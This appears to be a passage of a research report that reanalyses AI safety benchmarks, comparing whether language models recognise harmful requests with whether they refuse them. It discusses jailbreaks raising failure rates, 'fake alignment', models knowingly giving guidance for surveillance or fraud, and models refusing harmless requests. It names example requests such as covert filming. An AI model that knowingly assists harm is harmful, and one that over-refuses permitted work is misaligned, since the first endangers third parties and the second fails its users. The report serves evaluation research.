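The CSS is the share of questions that the model passes in both forms. A question passed in both forms adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the sum, one failed in both adds 1 × 0 = 0, and one with different results adds 0 because the bracket is 0. The CSS can therefore never be higher than the lower of the two pass rates. The CS also includes the questions that the model fails in both forms, so a model that failed everything would have a CS of 100% and a CSS of 0.

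Baichuan2-13B, an open Chinese model, gave safe answers to 100% of the open-ended questions and passed 45.33% of the multiple-choice ones. (The published percentages fit a test of 75 questions, which makes that 34 passes.) Because it never failed an open-ended question, its two results for a question match only when it passes the multiple-choice version, so its CS is 45.33%. It failed no question in both formats, so its CSS is also 45.33%, and neither score adds information to the multiple-choice result.

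Qwen-7B passed 97.33% of the open-ended questions (73 of 75) and 54.67% of the multiple-choice ones (41 of 75). The unknown is k, the number of questions it failed in both forms:

| | Passed multiple choice | Failed multiple choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe open-ended answer | 39 + k | 34 − k | 73 |
| Unsafe open-ended answer | 2 − k | k | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 34 | 75 |

There were only two unsafe answers, so k is 0, 1 or 2. The CS is (39 + 2k)/75, which gives 52%, 54.67% or 57.33%. The two totals alone therefore limit the CS to a range of about five percentage points.

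More generally, the CS can't exceed 100% minus the gap between the two pass rates. If the pass rates add up to more than 100%, the CS also can't be lower than their sum minus 100%. The range between these limits is wider for models that fail more often in both forms. Vicuna-33B has pass rates of 85.33% and 57.33%, so its range runs from 42.67% to 72%, and the results for single questions would add information.

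Wang and colleagues present the CSS as a more credible estimate of a model's safety, one that lowers the scores of models that have only memorised the style of a safe answer. But when nearly all of a model's open-ended answers are safe, its CSS is almost the same as its multiple-choice score. For Qwen-7B, the CSS can be at most 2.67 points lower.

Agreement on single requests also depends on the passing score the evaluator sets. In *Safety for Whom?*, models described what the user intended to do, who might be harmed, how, and with what consequence. GPT-4.1 graded the description of the harm out of 5, and a model was counted as understanding a request if it scored at least 3 and identified the intended action correctly. The researchers sensibly chose 3 because it best matched human verdicts, but a passing score of 4 would have changed the measured agreement even if the models stayed the same.

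### Correcting for chance

Two tests can give matching results on many requests just because a model passes most requests on both. If a model passes 95% of requests on each test and its failures on the two are unrelated, it will pass both on 0.95 × 0.95 of the requests and fail both on 0.05 × 0.05, so the results will match on 90.5% of requests. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the same figure for this case. At these pass rates, a CS of 90% would be no evidence of a link between the tests.

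*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same problem in LLM judges. Their safety labels for different versions of a response usually matched, but the agreement was much weaker after correcting for chance. Some of the raw agreement arose because one label was so common.

Cohen's kappa makes this correction. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to find out whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures, and the calculation works equally well for one model that takes two tests:

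κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa compares the observed agreement, which is the CS, with the agreement expected by chance, which is O × M + (1 − O) × (1 − M), where O and M are the pass rates. Kappa is 1 when every result matches, 0 when the results match as often as they would by chance, and negative when they match less often. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the pass rates are equal, a kappa of 0.3, for example, is what we would expect if the model copied 30% of its results from one test to the other and produced the rest independently.

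For Baichuan2-13B, chance agreement is 1 × 0.4533 + 0 × 0.5467 = 0.4533. Observed agreement is the same, so kappa is 0. Klein and colleagues show that this happens whenever exactly one of the two pass rates is 100%. GPT-3.5-Turbo passed 100% of the open-ended questions and 96% of the multiple-choice ones, so its kappa is also 0, even though its CS is 96%. If both rates were 100%, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined.

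Neither of these two models gave an unsafe open-ended answer, so there were no failures for the multiple-choice test to predict, and their results don't show that recognition and refusal are unrelated. Qwen-7B is hardly more informative, with a kappa between −0.05 and 0.06 depending on k. Even if it failed the multiple-choice versions of both questions it answered unsafely, its kappa would be close to zero, because its pass rates on the two tests are too far apart to allow a high value.

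A test of 75 questions makes these problems worse because it is far too small to estimate kappa precisely. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and it was especially wide when pass rates were near 0% or 100%.

### The ceiling problem

The same lack of failures is also a problem for comparisons across models. If every model refuses every request, the indirect scores are all identical and their correlation with any other score is undefined. If nearly every model refuses nearly every request, the correlation can be calculated but is mostly noise. The score of a model that gives safe answers 97% of the time will vary by chance by about two percentage points from one set of 75 questions to another, which is as large as many of the differences between models near the ceiling.

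Gringras also compared the two forms on BBQ, a test of social bias. Multiple-choice scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7%, and open-ended scores from 97.5% to 100%. With 120 open-ended answers per model, the best models had no failures and the worst had three. These differences are too small to show whether the two forms rank the models the same way.

Tests of plain harmful requests often have this problem. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard with results for 81 models. On three of its four datasets of harmful prompts, the mean pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with a mean of 67%, separated the models.

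HarmBench measures more than one tendency. About a quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues found that performance on these correlated only loosely with performance on direct harmful requests (a correlation of 0.45). They suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a model has memorised. If so, a direct test could predict refusals of dangerous requests well and still correlate poorly with the overall HarmBench score.

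Whether scores reach the ceiling depends on the models and the requests. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where 1 means that a model refused everything, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on the English prompts. Most other models scored well below that, and many scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries. An evaluator can therefore get more variation by using borderline requests or jailbreaks. The direct test then has to use the same material, because if only the indirect test includes a jailbreak, a gap between the scores may just measure how well the jailbreak works.

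### What harmless controls add

A model that flags and refuses everything has a CS and a CSS of 100% when tested only on harmful requests, even though it can't tell them from harmless ones.

Adding an equal number of harmless requests reveals the model's failure in its CSS, which falls to 50%, but not in its CS. The CS stays at 100% because the model wrongly flags and wrongly refuses every harmless request, so its results on the two tests still match. Kappa is also at its maximum of 1 if the evaluator calculates it from passes and failures, because the model passes every harmful request and fails every harmless one on both tests.

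The comparison should use what the model did rather than whether it was right. For each request, the evaluator records whether the model flagged it and whether the model refused it. A model that flags and refuses every request then has an undefined kappa, because neither its flags nor its refusals vary. A model that flags and refuses only the harmful requests has a kappa of 1.

Controls also help to explain a gap between the tests. Suppose a model flags 90% of harmful prompts but refuses only 70% of them, and flags 30% of harmless prompts but refuses only 10%. It may separate harmful from harmless requests equally well in both tests and just be more likely to call a prompt unsafe than to refuse it. Without the harmless prompts, it would seem to recognise much more harm than it refuses.

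Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, makes this idea precise. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. They call the refusal of an unsafe request a hit and the refusal of a safe one a false alarm, and calculate two numbers from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA:

- Discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(FA), is higher when the model separates unsafe from safe requests better.
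- The criterion, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)], is lower when the model refuses more readily.

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The same formulas work for a direct test if flagging replaces refusing. In the example above, d′ is 1.81 on both tests, while c is −0.38 for flagging and 0.38 for refusing. The model therefore distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones equally well on both tests, but flags requests more readily than it refuses them. This suggests that the developer should work on the model's threshold for refusing rather than its knowledge of harm, though the matching d′ doesn't make the model any safer for people whom the unrefused requests would harm.

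The threshold shifts easily with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied this prompt for 13 models, and all 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. The evidence is much better for the ten open models, which were tested on 850 requests each, than for the three proprietary ones, which were tested on no more than 30 each. A paired test should therefore use the same system prompt in both halves, because a difference in prompts may itself produce a gap between the two measures.

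A comparison of the two measures should also use the same harmless prompts for both. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that a model can seem well calibrated on one set of harmless prompts and refuse many of those in another. If the two measures used different sets, readers could easily mistake a difference between the prompts for a difference between recognition and refusal.

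## Do models that do well on one test do well on the other?

Models that do well on one test do not reliably do well on the other. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 gave the same models harmful requests both as plain requests and as multiple-choice questions. Every model scored higher on the plain requests, and the models that gave the fewest harmful answers were often not the ones that scored highest on the multiple-choice questions. The main evidence that the two measures agree is *SafetyBench*, in which Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between multiple-choice scores and the safety of written answers. But they tested only six models, and many of their questions are about safety knowledge rather than harmful requests.

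In all four studies, the direct tests ask a model to choose or label responses, or to say what is safe to do. Only *LinguaSafe* asks which prompts are unsafe, and it reports few of its direct and indirect scores separately.

### How far apart the scores are

Wang and colleagues wrote the safety questions for *Fake Alignment* by hand, apparently 15 on each of five topics, and often disguised the harmful purpose or placed it in a scenario. They tested 14 chat models from 2023, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude, and open models with 6 to 33 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to judge the open-ended answers, and in a check its judgments matched human ones about 92% of the time.

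On average, the models answered 94.7% of the open-ended questions safely but passed only 50.9% of the multiple-choice versions. The open-ended scores ranged from 85% to 100%, and the multiple-choice scores from 11% to 96%. MOSS, an open Chinese model, gave safe answers to 71 of the 75 open-ended questions and passed 8 of the multiple-choice versions.

Wang and colleagues had already found a smaller gap in other people's benchmarks, where models averaged 94.94% on open-ended tests and 78.3% on multiple choice. Those benchmarks used different questions for the two forms, so the multiple-choice questions might have covered harder subjects. The paired test rules out that explanation, though its wider gap is probably due in part to its strict passing rule for multiple choice.

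In *SG-Bench*, Mou and colleagues tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,442 harmful requests. These are the failure rates, in percent:

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Choosing the better response | Safety judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.02 | 4.30 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 13.56 | 6.45 | 15.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00 | 23.58 | 20.53 | 10.64 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.07 | 39.55 | 8.18 | 31.66 |
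| Llama-2-7B | 0.28 | 11.75 | 56.24 | 26.66 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.35 | 39.35 | 46.60 | 36.85 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.42 | 8.54 | 31.62 | 32.25 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 26.88 | 52.70 | 39.08 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.69 | 26.93 | 15.81 | 15.19 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.39 | 35.46 | 9.36 | 50.06 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.01 | 25.08 | 11.44 | 22.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.08 | 7.37 | 66.08 | 42.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.70 | 47.07 | 15.39 | 40.43 |
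| Average | 0.80 | 23.47 | 26.52 | 28.56 |

The models almost never failed on plain requests, but they failed on more than a quarter of the direct questions. Jailbreaks raised the average indirect failure rate to 23%, close to the rates on the two direct tests, but different models failed often on each kind of test. Llama-3-8B had the second-lowest failure rate on jailbreaks and the highest on choosing the better response. Qwen1.5-14B had the second-highest rate on jailbreaks and the third-lowest on choosing the better response. A developer who picked Qwen1.5-14B over Llama-3-8B because it was better at choosing responses would have a model that failed on jailbreaks more than five times as often.

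The third study is *SALAD-Bench*. Li and colleagues took the requests for their three-option questions from the same collection of about 21,000 that they used for the indirect test, so the two forms overlap without matching request for request. For the eight models in their main multiple-choice results, the percentages are:

| Model | Safe answers to requests | Valid accuracy | Overall accuracy | Questions rejected |
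|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 99.77 | 58.33 | 22.23 | 61.87 |
| InternLM-20B | 96.81 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 96.81 | 37.06 | 9.66 | 73.93 |
| Qwen-72B | 94.40 | 68.65 | 68.44 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 93.49 | 88.96 | 88.96 | 0 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 91.60 | 71.43 | 71.43 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 88.32 | 78.71 | 44.19 | 43.85 |
| Yi-34B | 87.13 | 29.09 | 27.71 | 4.76 |

GPT-4 got similar scores in both forms. InternLM-20B gave safe answers more often than GPT-4 did but got almost none of the multiple-choice questions right, probably in large part because it left out the required markers. Claude 2 was the safest model in the indirect test and rejected most of the direct questions.

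### Whether the tests rank models in the same order

None of the three papers reports a rank correlation between its direct and indirect tests, so the table below gives Spearman's ρ, calculated for this report from the published scores. The last column shows how far from zero ρ would have to be for chance alone to produce a value that extreme less than 5% of the time.

| Study | Direct test | Indirect test | Models | ρ | Needed |
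|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Choosing the safe answer | Open-ended questions | 14 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Mou and colleagues | Choosing the better response | Plain requests | 13 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Mou and colleagues | Choosing the better response | Jailbreaks | 13 | −0.15 | 0.56 |
| Mou and colleagues | Safety judgements | Plain requests | 13 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Mou and colleagues | Safety judgements | Jailbreaks | 13 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
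| Li and colleagues | Valid accuracy | Plain requests | 8 | −0.31 | 0.74 |
| Li and colleagues | Overall accuracy | Plain requests | 8 | −0.51 | 0.74 |

None of the multiple-choice correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the true correlations may not be zero. With 14 models, a ρ of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.81, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when several are versions of one another.

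In *Fake Alignment*, the two forms ranked 58 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order and 24 in opposite orders, with ties in the other 9. The multiple-choice test would therefore usually, but far from always, have shown which of two models answered more safely. In *SG-Bench*, scores for choosing the better response and for resisting jailbreaks ranked only 33 of 78 pairs in the same order, slightly worse than chance.

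The exception in the table is the correlation of 0.72 between safety judgements and plain requests. It would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but much of it comes from the three proprietary models, which never failed on plain requests and had the three lowest failure rates on safety judgements. Among the ten open models, ρ falls to 0.40, and the correlation for choosing the better response falls from 0.33 to −0.02. Safety judgements may therefore help to tell a carefully trained commercial model from a small open one, though most people could guess that difference without a test. They seem less useful for ranking the open models.

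The scores on plain requests are also very close to the maximum. Eight of the 13 models gave six or fewer unsafe answers to the 1,442 requests, so their ranks depend on a few verdicts by the judge, Llama Guard, which probably missed some unsafe answers. For example, Qwen1.5-14B ranks above Llama-2-7B because it gave one unsafe answer and Llama-2-7B gave four.

The negative correlations in *SALAD-Bench* are too fragile to support the conclusion that safer models are worse at multiple choice. Li and colleagues give multiple-choice scores for four more models in an appendix, and including them, for twelve in total, changes ρ for valid accuracy from −0.31 to 0.12. (This assumes that their "Mistral-7B" is the newer of the two versions they tested.) Leaving out InternLM-20B, with its formatting problem, raises ρ to 0.37. For overall accuracy, which counts rejected questions as wrong, ρ stays negative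 with twelve models, at −0.27. That makes some sense, since Claude 2 and Llama-2-13B refuse many harmful requests and also many multiple-choice questions about such requests.

### Agreement across topics

The two forms agree better about which topics are difficult than about which models are safe. Averaging the scores of Wang and colleagues' 14 models on each topic gives these percentages:

| Topic | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
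|---|---|---|
| Civic virtue | 62.4 | 97.1 |
| Fairness | 52.4 | 98.1 |
| Individual harm | 51.9 | 94.8 |
| Privacy | 49.0 | 94.8 |
| Legality | 38.6 | 88.6 |

Models did worst on legality in both forms. This topic includes questions about theft and about passing a drug test while still using drugs. Models did best on civic virtue and fairness in both forms, though the order of the two was reversed.

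This is only weak evidence, because it comes from five topics with about 15 questions on each. But it suggests that direct tests could be useful even if they don't rank models correctly. A developer could run a cheap multiple-choice test to find a model's weak topics, then spend the budget for judging answers on those.

### Direct tests also disagree with each other

In *SG-Bench*, the correlation between two direct tests, choosing the better response and making safety judgements, is only 0.43, even though Mou and colleagues built both from the same requests and pairs of responses. This makes a weak correlation between direct and indirect scores harder to interpret.

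A model's results on the two tests can differ widely. When given a harmless and a harmful response side by side, ChatGLM3-6B failed to choose the harmless one only 9% of the time. When it had to label responses one at a time, it failed 50% of the time, no better than chance. Llama-2-7B did worse at choosing than at labelling, failing on 56% of the choices and 27% of the labels.

The two indirect tests, plain requests and jailbreaks, correlate even more weakly, at 0.30. The four correlations between a direct and an indirect test average 0.32. So in this study, a direct and an indirect test agree about as well as two indirect tests and only slightly less than two direct ones. Whether a test is direct or indirect may matter less than it seems, because any change in how an evaluator presents the requests can reorder the models.

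Li and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent answers within a single format. They compared each model's answers to the "safe" and "unsafe" versions of the same question. A model that picks A and B as safe, for example, should pick C as unsafe. GPT-4's answers were consistent for 87% of the sets, Tulu-2-70B's for 56% and Qwen-72B's for 44%. None of the other nine models got above 31%. Vicuna-13B, an open model, answered 39% of the questions correctly but never gave a consistent pair. Rejected questions and formatting errors lower these figures, and the confusing instructions for the "unsafe" version probably do too. Still, a direct score that depends this much on the wording of the question is unlikely to predict behaviour well.

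### The strong correlation in *SafetyBench*

For the version of *SafetyBench* published at the ACL conference in 2024, Zhang and colleagues took 70 of their Chinese multiple-choice questions, ten from each category, and rewrote each one as a user's message in two ways. One question was about keeping food from drying out in the microwave. The constrained message listed the possible solutions and asked which were good. The open-ended message just asked what to do. The team then judged the safety of the written answers by hand. The percentages of correct or safe answers were:

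| Model | Multiple choice | Constrained message | Open-ended message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 60.0 | 64.3 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 54.3 | 60.0 | 81.4 |
| InternLM-7B (v1.1) | 50.0 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Llama-2-Chinese-13B | 44.3 | 48.6 | 78.6 |
| Baichuan-13B | 22.9 | 38.6 | 75.7 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. It was 0.99 between multiple choice and the constrained messages, and 0.91 between multiple choice and the open-ended ones. The first figure isn't very surprising, because a constrained message is nearly the same question in a more conversational form. The second is better evidence of a link with ordinary use. The models are in the same order in both columns except for one tie, and the correlation is still 0.81 without GPT-4.

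The design also has an advantage over the other studies. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that at least one of the six models had got wrong, so the scores weren't all crowded near 100%. Even so, the best and worst models' open-ended scores differ by only 11 answers out of 70. Choosing questions this way also makes the gap between the averages hard to interpret, because it selects questions on which multiple-choice scores were low.

 

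The microwave question is one where the user wants a safe answer, though, and the correlation may not extend to requests for harmful help.

Comparing *SafetyBench* with *SALAD-Bench* suggests that this difference matters. On the English questions in *SafetyBench*, with five worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna-33B scored 73.1% and Llama-2-13B scored 67.2%. On the harmful requests in *SALAD-Bench*, Vicuna-33B answered safely 54% of the time and Llama-2-13B 97% of the time. Across the nine models that appear in both sets of results, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.08. The two teams used different questions and possibly different versions of some models, so this is weaker evidence than a paired test, but it makes it unlikely that the correlation of 0.91 would hold for harmful requests.

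### General capability as an explanation

Where the scores correlate, this may be because some models are more capable than others. A more capable model understands questions and follows format instructions better, and it has often had more careful safety training. It could therefore do better on both tests even if recognising harm had no effect on whether it refused.

Data from Wang and colleagues allow a rough check. They gave their 14 models 100 science exam questions, unrelated to safety, from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The aim was to show that the models could handle multiple choice in general, and the average score of 76.2% supports that. But the models also rank almost the same on these questions as on the multiple-choice safety questions (ρ = 0.92).

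The science scores predict open-ended safety nearly as well as the multiple-choice safety scores do, with a ρ of 0.43 compared with 0.49. A partial correlation estimates how much of the 0.49 would remain among models with equal science scores:

(0.494 − 0.925 × 0.430) / √[(1 − 0.925²) × (1 − 0.430²)] = 0.28

With 14 models, a value of 0.28 could easily be due to chance. The calculation can't separate scientific knowledge from skill at multiple choice, because the science test used that format too. It also doesn't show that capability is irrelevant to safety, since understanding a disguised request better may lead a model to refuse it.

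Larger models were much better at choosing the better response in the multiple-choice test, but hardly any safer on the other three tests. Mou and colleagues base their conclusion that larger models are safer on the average failure rate over all four tests. For Llama-2, that average falls from 23.7% to 18.2% between the 7B and 13B versions, but without the multiple-choice test it rises slightly, from 12.9% to 13.7%. For Qwen1.5, the average falls from 30.8% to 19.9% between the 7B and 14B versions, but only from 25.5% to 23.8% without the multiple-choice test.

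If capability explains most of the correlation, a direct test could still help someone choosing between very different models. It would be less help to a developer comparing two versions of one model that are equally capable but have had different safety training. In *Fake Alignment*, six of the seven pairs of models from the same family are in the same order on both tests. But in five of those six pairs, the safer model also did better on the science questions, so capability may explain the agreement there too.

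### Picking out unsafe prompts, and newer models

Ning and colleagues tested nine models, the newest from March 2025, on *LinguaSafe*. They report that Unsafe Rates in the indirect test were relatively low, while Oversensitivity Rates and the "True Negative Rate" from the direct test were consistently higher.

These results mean that the models did worse on the direct test, as in the other studies, only if the "True Negative Rate" is the rate at which models missed unsafe prompts. The paper doesn't make clear whether it is. The Oversensitivity Rate doesn't resolve this, because it averages results from both tests.

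Ning and colleagues report separate direct and indirect scores for only two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and they don't say whether a model got the same result on a given prompt in both tests. For the other models, the main results are combined vulnerability scores. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, have better average scores than the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but without separate scores we can't tell which test accounts for the difference.

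The results by language show one sign of disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B had high Unsafe Rates in English, Serbian, Korean and Bengali, yet its vulnerability score in Korean, 31.00, is its best in any of the 12 languages. That score is the average of the two tests, so the model must have done well enough on the direct test in Korean to offset its unsafe answers. Its direct test result did not offset them in the same way in Bengali, where its vulnerability score, 47.02, is its worst.

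The models in all these studies are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Gringras tested newer models and found similar rankings in both forms, but the questions were about sycophancy, and a model can fail those without being asked for anything harmful.

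## When a model recognises that a request is harmful, does it refuse it?

Models refuse harmful requests more often when they recognise the harm, but they still answer many that they recognise as harmful. In *Safety for Whom?*, nine models together refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of those they didn't. The difference varied widely between models. Gemma 4 E4B refused requests it understood about twice as often as those it didn't, while Baichuan-Omni-1.5 refused both at nearly the same rate.

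### The four outcomes

A harmful request in a paired test has one of four outcomes:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | The model identifies the harm and withholds help | The model identifies the harm and helps anyway |
| Missed | The model withholds help without identifying the harm | The model helps without identifying the harm |

A direct test measures only whether a model recognises that a request is harmful, and an indirect test measures only whether it refuses the request. Recognition is linked to refusal if the model refuses a larger share of the harmful requests it recognises than of those it doesn't.

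A model that answers a harmful request because it missed the harm needs to get better at recognising such requests, while one that recognised the harm and answered anyway needs to get better at refusing them. A model can also refuse a harmful request without recognising the harm. This protects people just as well on that occasion, but *Safety for Whom?* warns that such a model may fail on unfamiliar requests and refuse harmless ones.

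### Asking about the same request

*Safety for Whom?* contains 2,902 requests, each combining a spoken question with a video clip of 3 to 10 seconds filmed from the user's point of view. In one, the user asks the assistant to film a woman without her noticing. People wrote 393 requests, and language models wrote the others, which 15 annotators checked. The harm may fall on the user, someone in view, someone elsewhere or nobody in particular.

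In the indirect test, the model answered as an assistant built into the user's smart glasses. In the direct test, it received the same clip and question with instructions to analyse the request rather than carry it out. One prompt asked about the intended action, and another asked about possible harm but said that the request might be harmless. The grader scored the description of the harm out of 5, with one point for the right victim and two each for the mechanism and the consequence. A model counted as understanding a request if it identified the right action and scored at least 3 points.

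The paper gives the share of requests with each outcome, from which the percentages in this table follow:

| Model | Requests understood | Refused when understood | Refused when not understood | Refusals made without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48 | 63 | 30 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71 | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 83 | 88 | 65 | 13 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 51 | 30 | 15 | 32 |
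| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 40 | 42 | 26 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31 | 23 | 9 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47 | 30 | 18 | 41 |
| VITA-1.5 | 14 | 31 | 25 | 83 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 20 | 36 | 33 | 79 |

All nine models refused more often when they understood the request. The difference averages 16 percentage points within a model, but pooling the models' results inflates it to 26 points because Muse Spark, a Meta model, both understood and refused far more requests than the others. It accounts for over a third of all the requests that a model understood and refused. Without it, the pooled refusal rate is 40% when the model understood the request and 23% when it did not.

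Knowing whether a model understood a request changes the best guess about whether it refused for only one of the nine models, Gemma, where it raises the accuracy of that guess from 54% to 67%. Of the other eight, Muse Spark usually refused whether or not it understood the request, and seven answered at least half the time in both cases, though Gemini only just did so for the requests it understood. This measure is crude because it ignores smaller differences, such as Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's refusal rate rising from 9% for requests it didn't understand to 23% for those it did. The correlation between understanding and refusal reflects these differences, but it is also weak, ranging from 0.02 for Baichuan to 0.33 for Gemma.

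Gemini had recognised the harm in 62% of the requests that it answered unsafely, and VITA in only 13%. Teaching a model to spot harm would therefore address most of VITA's unsafe answers but a minority of Gemini's.

Results for different victims also suggest that a model can understand requests better without refusing more of them. Gemini understood 84% of the requests that would harm someone in view and only 47% of those that would harm the user, yet it gave unsafe answers to 57% of the first group and 56% of the second. Gemma did give fewer unsafe answers to the group it understood better (51% compared with 63%). The groups contain different requests, so some other difference between them could have hidden an effect of understanding in Gemini's case.

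### What counts as understanding and refusal

To pass in *Safety for Whom?*, a model must do more than recognise that a request is harmful. A model that correctly describes how the harm would happen but names the wrong victim and consequence scores 2 and fails. A model also fails if it describes the action but leaves out that the user wants to do it secretly. Some of the refusals "without understanding" may therefore come from models that recognised a danger.

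This matters most for VITA and Baichuan, which described the intended action correctly only 34% and 48% of the time. They may have had as much trouble understanding the speech and video as recognising the harm. Still, Baichuan refused the hidden-camera request but judged it harmless in the direct test.

The instructions for judging refusals could make the link between understanding and refusal look stronger than it is. Under them, a response counted as safe if it showed awareness that the user's intent could be unsafe, whether or not it went on to help, and a model that understands a risk is more likely to mention it. A response counted as unsafe if the model couldn't make out the video, and such a model would probably fail the questions about harm as well. Random grading errors, by contrast, would make the link look weaker.

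All the requests were harmful, so a model that turned down a third of everything would produce much the same figures as Baichuan.

### Asking about the same kind of harm

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) compared recognition and compliance in seven areas of wrongdoing, with 20 scenarios per area and two prompts per scenario. The analytical prompt asked the model to identify the harm, analyse the violations and recommend protections. The operational prompt asked for help committing the harm and avoiding detection. Five open models, with 12 to 70 billion parameters, answered each prompt three times.

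A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Bugaud counted a scenario as "hypocrisy" if the tested model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm in the analytical version and at least 3 for harmful guidance in the operational one. Each area has 20 scenarios and five tested models, which makes 100 pairs of model and scenario.

| Area | Operational answers that gave guidance (%) | Pairs with recognition and guidance (%) |
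|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7 | 4 |
| Corruption | 21.7 | 13 |
| Environmental crime | 24.7 | 14 |
| Election manipulation | 25.0 | 14 |
| Labour abuse | 49.7 | 39 |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7 | 53 |
| Surveillance | 85.7 | 79 |

The last column is a share of all pairs, not just those in which the model recognised the harm, and Bugaud doesn't report how many of those there were. This makes little difference for surveillance, where the models gave guidance in at least 79% of the pairs in which they recognised the harm. The figure is 79% if they recognised it in all 100 pairs, and higher if they recognised it in fewer.

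Bugaud concludes that models that recognise trafficking almost never provide guidance. This follows if the models recognised nearly all the trafficking scenarios, since 4 cases of guidance out of 100 is 4%. If they recognised only 10 scenarios, 4 cases would be 40%. The low number of cases doesn't show how many scenarios the models recognised.

The two columns also rise together. If models recognised the harm about equally often in every area, the range from 4% to 79% would mostly reflect how often they complied. The range is therefore good evidence that models often comply knowingly in some areas and rarely in others, but weaker evidence that recognition works differently in each.

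The measured compliance rate depends on the score at which a response counts as compliance. A score of 3 meant substantive but not necessarily very good guidance. With a threshold of 4 instead of 3, compliance falls from 85.7% to 56.7% for surveillance and from 49.7% to 5.7% for labour abuse. The hypocrisy rates would presumably fall too, but Bugaud reports them only for the lower threshold.

A more serious problem is that the two prompts share a subject but differ in wording and purpose. The analytical prompt casts the model in a role such as auditor or advocate and tells it that there is a harm to find. In the operational prompts, 81% of the users claim a role, such as official or manager, and 47% describe the task in engineering terms. A model might explain the dangers of workplace surveillance in response to the analytical prompt but fail to recognise the harm in a manager's request for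 a monitoring system. If it fulfilled that request, the hypocrisy rate would still count this as knowing compliance.

A more closely matched test would show the model the manager's own words and ask whether granting the request could cause harm, as *Safety for Whom?* does. Without that step, the 79% for surveillance probably overestimates how often models recognised a harmful request and then granted it. No human checked the scores. A second language model agreed closely with the first about which answers gave guidance, but both could make the same mistakes.

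Bugaud repeated the test on five proprietary models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. The highest rate in a single category was 40%, for GPT-5.2 on scientific fraud. There is no hypocrisy rate for these models, but the Claude models complied so seldom that they must rarely have complied with requests they recognised as harmful. Copilot adds its own instructions and filters, so some of the refusals may not have come from the models.

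### Reading recognition from the answer

An evaluator can also look for recognition in the response to the harmful request, without asking the model a separate question. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, used this method for models that take images as well as text. A language model judged each response twice, once for whether it named, described, alluded to or warned about the specific danger, and once for whether it withheld the help. Lee and colleagues call the four possible results genuine refusal (recognised and refused), informed compliance (recognised and answered), blind refusal (missed and refused) and deflection (missed and answered).

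This avoids Bugaud's problem, because both judgements are about the same response to the same wording. It also shows that the model raised the danger without being asked about it, which an answer to a leading question can't show.

But a model might not mention a harm it could identify. If it replies "I can't help with that", the method classes the refusal as blind, even if the model could have explained the danger. If it lists hiding places for a camera without comment, the method classes the answer as a miss. Gemini gave this kind of answer in *Safety for Whom?*, after identifying the privacy harm in the separate test. The same behaviour can therefore count as knowing compliance in one study and as a failure to recognise harm in another.

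We also expect recognition and refusal to coincide more often when both are judged from the same response, even if the models are no better at acting on what they recognise. Many models usually explain why they are refusing a request, while a model that helps has less reason to mention the danger. Lee and colleagues don't publish counts for the four outcomes, so we can't check how large this effect is.

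### Judging an action and then taking it

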